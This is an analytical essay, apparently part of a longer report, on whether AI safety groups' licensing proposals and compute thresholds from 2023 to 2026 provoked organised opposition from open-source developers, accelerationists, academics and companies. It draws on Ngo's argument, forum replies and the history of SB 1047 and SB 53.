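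By 2026, reporting requirements had the most support among legislators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts and laws in California and New York. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the state rules into federal law and then override state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

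### Which rules reached academics directly

A rule affects academics directly if it puts a duty on them or their universities, and indirectly if it stops a company from publishing a model they would have studied. Most academic complaints about SB 1047 were about the indirect effect.

The proposals with low thresholds would have covered academic and public research. BLOOM's training on a French public supercomputer had already passed 10²³ FLOP. The Center for AI Safety's threshold based on MMLU scores could have covered a doctoral student's fine-tuned Llama 2, and PauseAI's example threshold would have covered ordinary laboratory projects.

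Gladstone's plan would have restricted academic research more than any other proposal, because it proposed controls on publishing research as well as models. Mowshowitz notes that its examples included FlashAttention, a faster way to run a central step in language models, and DPO, a simpler way to train them on human preferences. Both came largely from researchers at Stanford. Under the plan, even researchers who had never trained a large model could have had to worry about whether publishing a paper was legal.

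Higher thresholds place almost no direct burden on universities. A university would have had to spend about $700,000 on one training run to reach the registration tier of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, and *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024) mentions that research applicants were exempt from permit fees. In practice, Biden's order, the final text of SB 1047, and SB 53 all leave universities with few or no duties.

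New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, explicitly exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. If a university sold a frontier model outright, the buyer would take on the duties of a large developer.

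## Whether the proposals made the opponents

In the summer of 2024 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, told others in AI safety that they had helped to create their own opposition. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) presents his argument that the community keeps acting in ways that would increase its power, whatever its motives. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to prevent the release of research and model weights. Ngo wrote that outsiders can't check these motives, so they judge by who would gain power, and they resist. One of his examples of this resistance was an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI.

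He meant effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which began on Twitter in 2022. Its followers want AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible.

### Ngo's argument

In the comments under the post, Ngo wrote that safety advocates' hostility to open source played a significant role in turning e/acc from a scattering of anonymous accounts into an organised political force. He called that hostility "perhaps the single biggest driver".

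He argued that people form a movement much more easily when they have an enemy. He had seen e/acc flags that adapted a libertarian "come and take it" banner to graphics chips, and he thought they were a direct response to proposals for governing AI. He also knew several principled libertarians who were too mature to fall for internet jokes but had moved towards the accelerationists because both opposed SB 1047.

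Ngo also compared the dispute with Silicon Valley's quarrel with the Democrats. Left-leaning media had been hostile to the industry for years before the industry organised to push back, so a grievance doesn't by itself produce a political fight. Opponents of regulation could also have focused on issues other than AI. Vivek Ramaswamy, for example, who ran for the Republican presidential nomination, strongly favoured innovation and opposed regulation but had no strong views on AI.

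The flags and the libertarians are weaker evidence for a claim about open source than they seem. Someone who puts a graphics chip on a flag is objecting to controls on hardware, and a libertarian could dislike SB 1047 without ever having used an open model. The comparison with the Democrats suggests that organised opposition needs a trigger, but it doesn't show what the trigger was in this case.

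Ngo also thought the links between e/acc and Donald Trump's supporters might lead to a White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. Much of this came true. Trump revoked President Biden's order on his first day back, and his staff rejected Utah's disclosure bill in 2026. But three months later, his economic adviser compared AI models to drugs that need approval. Ngo's critics could accept his whole prediction, because they thought such a White House would have been hostile anyway.

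When a commenter asked for more evidence, Ngo replied that no "legible evidence" came to mind. He called this kind of influence hard to pin down and said he was relying on impressions from knowing people in both communities. Few others had that access, so his impressions deserve some weight, but they can't establish how large the effect was.

He advised safety advocates to stop trying to cover every possible disaster. Those who think the danger will most likely come from a large laboratory or a government should basically ignore open source, he said, even though volunteers might conceivably build the dangerous system. He expected wide support for regulating the laboratories within a few years, unless advocates turned their proposals into a referendum on open source.

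### What the commenters answered

The main reply was that accelerationists support open source as a means to technological progress. Most people in AI safety don't think the fastest possible progress is good for the world, so the two groups would have clashed as soon as anyone proposed a policy that slowed AI down. Ngo thought this reasoning was far too weak to show that organised opposition was extremely likely in any case.

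Another commenter believed that e/acc had looked for lasting disagreements from early on. On this view, anything less than a promise that open models would be fine forever would have provoked much the same opposition, perhaps a little later. Safety groups also could not have controlled what everyone said. Geoffrey Hinton, who is independent of them, had already compared publishing model weights to giving everyone nuclear weapons.

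One commenter pointed out that OpenAI would probably gain if the safety community lost influence, but accepted that Ngo meant what he said. Another objected that Ngo wrote about open source as if it consisted of small groups of hackers, when Meta was the largest supplier of open weights.

A later reviewer of Ngo's post thought Ngo and his readers had greatly underestimated how hard it is to keep AI safety from becoming partisan. The reviewer argued that American voters sort themselves into two camps on most subjects, so any issue that becomes prominent will divide them, whatever its advocates say. This would explain why the dispute became so bitter after 2023, when AI became prominent, but it doesn't explain as well why open-source developers, who vote for both parties, opposed the proposals.

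Ngo and his critics were mostly arguing about e/acc. Many open-source developers had no connection to that movement, and what led accelerationists to become activists may not have motivated volunteers who fine-tune models at home.

### Howard as an example

A commenter on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, cited Jeremy Howard as someone the safety community had needlessly alienated. Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, disagreed. He said the paper had acknowledged each of Howard's major points, and that several of its authors had long written about the danger of concentrated power.

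O'Keefe thought Howard had reacted with moral outrage at the idea of licensing AI development, and that more polite writing wouldn't have prevented it. At a webinar in July 2023, he and his co-author had asked Howard whether he would still publish a system that turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the vote. Howard answered that AI isn't like an atom bomb. O'Keefe complained that this avoided the question of what to do if Howard was wrong.

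In O'Keefe's account, the licensing proposal caused the opposition, but only because Howard already believed strongly in open release. O'Keefe also thought that angry opponents come with trying to influence policy. So a proposal can make an opponent without being a mistake. Showing that it was a mistake would require an alternative that achieved most of the same safety and provoked much less anger. The Center for AI Safety had such an alternative, since a threshold ten times higher would have spared every popular open model of the day. It's harder to find one for O'Keefe's paper, which already suggested exempting models below about 10²⁶ FLOP.

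The commenter answered that some people would always have been angry, but that how many and how angry depended on what safety advocates did.

### People who say they changed their minds

The clearest first-person account of turning against AI safety is a LessWrong comment, apparently from 2023. The writer had liked AI safety when it meant working on neglected problems such as understanding how models work, but turned against it after it became, in the writer's view, "more about fear and opposition to progress". The reasons listed include hostility to open source and to competition. At the end, the writer worries that governments might ban open models and OpenAI's competitors.

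The provocation theory predicts this kind of change, but the writer's examples fit it badly. The main example of hostility to open source is OpenAI, which kept its models private for its own reasons. The other is OpenRAIL, a family of licences that forbid certain uses of a model. These licences grew out of the project that gave away BLOOM, a large model. The writer doesn't mention any safety group's licensing proposal in the comment.

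The commenter who argued with O'Keefe reported a smaller change. After listening again to parts of the July 2023 webinar, they felt much more sympathy for Howard than they had at the time, and found O'Keefe and his co-author less convincing. They called the argument over SB 1047 a disaster zone and thought the safety community should ask what it had done wrong. This shows that the proposals lost the community support among its own members, although the commenter still belongs to it and isn't a committed opponent.

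Other accounts describe people who became active without changing their views. In November 2023 Andrew Ng wrote in *Keep Open Source Free* that a year earlier he wouldn't have expected to spend so much time persuading governments not to outlaw open models. Jeffries was similarly surprised in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, because he had thought open source had won for good. Both already believed in open source but had come to think it was in danger.

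Some people also came to support safety legislation. An Astral Codex Ten post about the SB 1047 fight quotes Nathan Robinson, editor of the socialist magazine *Current Affairs*, who had dismissed most claims about AI as hype until he used the systems and found them very powerful. He supported legislation because of what the technology could do, so his case provides little evidence about how the safety groups campaigned.

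### Whether opposition came after the proposals

It did, but calls for control, new rules and protests followed one another so closely in 2023 that their order settles little.

| 2023 | Call for control, or new rule | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Altman asks the Senate for a licensing agency | |
| June | The Center for AI Safety and OpenAI support licensing in comments to NTIA | Kapoor and Narayanan argue against licensing |
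| July | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Howard's essay; Meta's statement supporting open release |
| August | The Center for AI Policy's launch proposal | Argument on LessWrong |
| October | Executive Order 14110; preparations for the British summit | Mozilla's joint statement |
| November | EU negotiators dispute the AI Act | Letter to President Biden; Ng speaks in San Francisco |
| December | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | IBM and Meta launch the AI Alliance |

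Howard answered a specific paper within days, and the LessWrong commenters answered a specific proposal, so it is fairly clear what prompted them. The large organised responses came between the end of October and December, when governments were acting, and about five months after the Center for AI Safety suggested its threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

Few open-source developers seem to have known about the lowest thresholds before 1a3orn's essay of January 2024, so those thresholds can't explain much of the organising in 2023. They could have influenced the campaign against SB 1047, which began the following month.

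Ngo's claim still partly holds, because he was writing about hostility to open source in general. People in AI safety had been publicly criticising Meta's releases since the first Llama model, and a developer could have resented that criticism without reading any comments submitted to a federal agency.

### Whom the opponents named

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard attacks licensing and surveillance from the first sentence of his summary. But he was answering a research paper, several of whose authors worked at large laboratories, so his target was not safety groups in the narrow sense. The investors' letter to President Biden was about his executive order. Mozilla's joint statement named no proposal, and the civil-society letter of March 2024 cited reports about the Commerce Department's plans.

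In *Keep Open Source Free*, Ng criticised the EU's AI Act for burdening the developers of large models. He accused some companies of exaggerating AI risks because they would rather not compete with open source, and said some non-profits and individuals exaggerated the risks too. After conversations at two international meetings in San Francisco, he also blamed an American faction that wanted to slow the spread of open models to keep them from the country's adversaries. His impression was that few senior American officials took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. If he was right, the safety groups had little influence on the motives of the officials most likely to restrict open weights.

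While SB 1047 was before the legislature in 2024, the investment firm Air Street pointed out in *California’s AI bill was an avoidable disaster* that the Center for AI Safety had sponsored the bill. The firm used the centre's earlier proposals as a reason not to trust it. It argued that safety groups tell officials that a rule affects only a tiny fraction of models, and hope that nobody notices how many useful models are in that fraction.

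This is good evidence that the 2023 thresholds damaged the later and much milder bill. SB 1047 would not have affected Llama 2, but its sponsor had earlier proposed rules that would have. However, Air Street's source for the earlier proposals was 1a3orn, so the two documents that rely most on the safety groups' record rest on the same research.

By 2026 opponents were naming safety groups less often. Microsoft's July letter contains no accusations. Two days earlier, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary about a possible ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* (2026). They warned that a ban would weaken American start-ups and leave a few AI giants with a monopoly. Willison thought it was reasonable to fear government limits after what had happened that summer to Claude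 Fable 5, a model that Anthropic hadn't even published.

Astral Codex Ten noted in August 2026 that some supporters of open weights still suspected the safety community, because nobody else had emerged as a more obvious enemy. The writer called the inference reasonable, since nobody can keep an open model permanently safe, but thought it mostly mistaken.

These documents can't show whether the safety groups' licensing proposals provoked the opposition, because people who write to a president cite the rule they want changed and seldom mention the group that first suggested something like it. Still, if those proposals had been the main grievance, more opponents would probably have quoted them.

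### Strict proposals and loud protests

If strictness caused opposition, the harshest proposals should have drawn the most protest. The record looks closer to the reverse.

| Proposal | What it required | How close it was to taking effect | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, June 2023 | Licence from about 10²³ FLOP | A comment to an agency that couldn't issue licences | Little public notice for seven months |
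| Executive Order 14110 | A report above 10²⁶ operations | Signed | Letter from investors and founders within four days |
| Center for AI Policy, April 2024 | Permits, with prison for serious offences | A model text for Congress to adopt | A few hostile posts |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Reasonable care and audits | Passed by both houses | Opposition from companies, academics and members of Congress |
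| President Trump's draft, May 2026 | Voluntary early access | Hours from signature | Three influential men lobbied the president, who cancelled the signing |

The most telling case is the Center for AI Policy's bill, which would have made it a crime to improve a frontier model without a permit but attracted far less attention than an order for companies to submit a report. Mowshowitz asked his Twitter followers to read the bill, and by his account one person, Jules Robins, did. Robins was delighted with it and mainly worried that officials might not be strict enough. A few think tank critics attacked particular clauses.

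The pattern probably arises because people mostly fight rules that are likely to take effect. Strict proposals may still have contributed to the opposition, because a proposal that goes unnoticed in April can supply quotations for a campaign in August, as Air Street showed. A fair comparison would need a strict rule and a mild one that were equally close to becoming law. No such pair exists, though SB 1047 before and after its amendments comes closest.

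### What happened when the rules became milder

The August amendments to SB 1047 won over Anthropic but none of the open-source critics who commented on them. SB 53 was better received. Meta called it a positive step, though Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, was open to a lighter law. In an essay quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he urged the bill's supporters to break it into smaller pieces. He suggested audits, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements, and expected serious work on any of them to produce something sensible. He also called the AI safety movement a long-term friend of anyone who wants technology to improve the world. SB 53 included the whistleblower protection and transparency requirements but not the audits. It has no clause that an open developer could not obey, so its milder reception gives some support to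 Ngo's advice to leave open source alone.

Elon Musk moved in the opposite direction. He endorsed SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2026 he was one of three men who spoke to President Trump before the voluntary order collapsed. He is unlikely to have found an optional review more burdensome than SB 1047's audits and liability. His case fits a change in his business or political interests much better than it fits any theory based on how strict the proposals were.

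The opponents who held out as the rules weakened were mainly investors and company heads. The open-source organisations are harder to judge, because the amended SB 1047 still contained a duty that worried them, and Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI all said in 2024 that they wanted effective regulation. There is almost no evidence either way about individual volunteers.

### Academics

Academics responded more to what a rule required. Kapoor and Narayanan rejected licensing in June 2023, the same month the Center for AI Safety filed its comment, so they were probably responding to the wider call for licences. In October they and Rishi Bommasani welcomed an order that required only reporting. Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047 and then helped lead the group whose recommendations shaped SB 53. These academics best fit the idea that critics objected to licensing, not to regulation in general. For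 the same reason, they aren't committed opponents, so the proposals can't have made them so.

The University of California researchers who opposed SB 1047 had a firmer objection, because they doubted the science behind any safety test. Other academics, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, supported the bill. Academics were never united on the issue, so the safety groups never had their united support to lose.

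Some academic hostility to AI safety arose for reasons unrelated to licences or open weights. Researchers who study discrimination and other harms from algorithms had struggled for years to attract money and attention. Some lost their jobs after raising such problems, often at companies that now invest heavily in alignment. They saw the people worried about extinction as better organised and better at recruiting students and placing allies in influential positions, and they feared that money and talent would go to that group. This did not make them opponents of regulation, since groups with similar concerns praised President Biden's order.

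Another reason, suggested by a commenter on Ngo's post, may be that computer scientists, unlike biologists, never got used to the idea that some research is too dangerous to do or publish. This seems plausible, and it would make many computer scientists dislike limits on release no matter who proposed them.

### Companies and investors

Meta and IBM had commercial reasons to oppose licensing before the safety groups published any thresholds. Meta gave models away partly because a free model weakens rivals that charge for theirs. At the Senate hearing in May 2023 where Altman asked for licensing, IBM's Christina Montgomery urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The Center for AI Safety's comment came the next month, so IBM can't have been reacting to it.

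IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 members and collaborators, including Intel, Oracle, Hugging Face and several universities. The alliance gave open developers and academics an organisation with money and lawyers, which volunteers had lacked. This helps explain how scattered dislike of licensing became a campaign, but not why the volunteers disliked licensing, since few of them had revenue to protect.

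Meta's conduct in 2026 partly tests the commercial explanation. The company moved to closed flagship models that year, so a limit on open weights would have threatened its most important products much less than before. It was still among the first to sign the letter that Microsoft published in July. Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to the president before the president dropped the voluntary order, which contained no limit on open weights. Meta may want to be able to publish its best models again, or it may want as few rules as possible. The second motive is also commercial, but it would have made Meta an opponent whatever the safety groups had said about Llama.

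Commercial opponents can sometimes be satisfied. Mistral, which had hired a former French digital minister as an adviser, lobbied heavily over the AI Act, and Air Street credits that lobbying with softening some of the Act's provisions on open models. Air Street thought opponents couldn't stop all AI safety regulation and should offer alternatives, such as clearer liability rules.

Li's case shows how hard it is to separate motives. Astral Codex Ten quotes a complaint that neither *Fortune*, which published her article against SB 1047, nor the members of Congress who cited it mentioned that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her start-up. That investment is a reason to examine her argument more closely, but she also worked on the disclosure rules that the firm then opposed.

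### Suspicion of the laboratories

On 16 May 2023 a senator asked Altman what he would do if he could set policy himself. He answered that he would form an agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape. When another senator suggested that an agency nimbler than Congress should handle the licensing, he said OpenAI would be enthusiastic.

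In his written answers, Altman proposed licensing only future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, not existing open models, and OpenAI told NTIA much the same. This was far milder than a threshold of 10²³ FLOP. But many more people heard Altman than read the Center for AI Safety's comment, so an open-source developer who learned of licensing that spring probably heard about it from the head of the leading AI company. That developer had an obvious reason to suspect a plan to keep out competitors, and would have had it even if no safety group had spoken.

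OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, which was evidence against the suspicion that large AI companies were behind it. Astral Codex Ten, whose sources were supporters of the bill, doubted that this had changed any opponent's mind or stopped any of them from calling the bill a plot by big AI companies. The same post says critics accused Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest because he owned part of an AI company. He gave away a stake worth about $20 million.

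At least one opponent rejected the theory. Air Street saw the large companies' influence in President Biden's order but acknowledged that they hadn't lobbied for the California bill. It also doubted that large technology companies get the rules they want. The EU's data protection law may give them some advantage over small competitors, for instance, but they would have blocked it if they could. The firm advised opponents to stop discussing motives, partly because officials don't like being told they've been duped.

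The suspicion lasted anyway. In July 2026 IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as lobbying for more restrictions on open models, but within days OpenAI signed the letter defending open models. Sceptics had more grounds to suspect Anthropic, which Axios called the industry's clearest public doubter of open weights at the frontier.

### Convictions older than the proposals

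Mowshowitz wrote in April 2024 that no compromise would win over Marc Andreessen, Yann LeCun or Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, "and also do the job at hand". He thought that any rule strong enough to control a dangerous model would have to restrict what strangers can do with it, and that this freedom is what supporters of open weights most want to protect. He did not claim that they would oppose every rule. He invited them to describe another way of achieving the same safety, and said that none had.

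LeCun's record is consistent with this. According to *Keep Open Source Free*, he shared Ng's view that governments should regulate applications instead of the underlying models. Such regulation would not cover the general models that worry Mowshowitz.

Belief in open software is also much older than these disputes. Microsoft's July 2026 letter begins with the programmers of the 1980s who challenged the idea that companies must keep tight control of their code, and presents open weights as the next stage of the same cause. Jeffries likewise relies on the success of Linux, and says the makers of closed models are among those telling the public that open source is bad. Someone who has spent twenty years giving software away could dislike having to get a licence to publish it without any provocation from the Center for AI Safety.

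Conviction alone doesn't explain when these opponents spoke out. Howard had been giving software away for years, but he wrote his long attack on licensing only when governments might adopt it. Ng and Jeffries likewise describe a belief that, before the proposals, they no longer had to defend. For people like them, the opposition came from the conviction and the proposals together. The useful question is how much of the threat came from safety groups, and in Ng's account they were one source among several.

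### Surveys

No survey of AI researchers or open-source developers seems to have included the same question about licensing or open weights both before and after the 2023 proposals. The large surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it might be. So nobody can say what share of developers became more hostile, or when.

The best-known poll on SB 1047 surveyed Californians in general. Opponents first published a poll whose wording the bill's supporters considered badly biased. People from both sides then agreed on a fairer description of the bill, and Californians supported it by 62 per cent to 25, according to Astral Codex Ten. Support was also strong among technology workers, but many of them have never trained or published a model. A single poll can't show whether anyone had changed their mind.

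Lists of signatures can't replace a survey taken before the proposals. Willison counted 235 companies behind the July 2026 letter, but companies that disagreed had no reason to sign anything, and most open developers aren't companies. The closest thing to such a survey is what people had published before May 2023. Howard and a few other well-known figures had published their views by then, but most of the volunteers had not.
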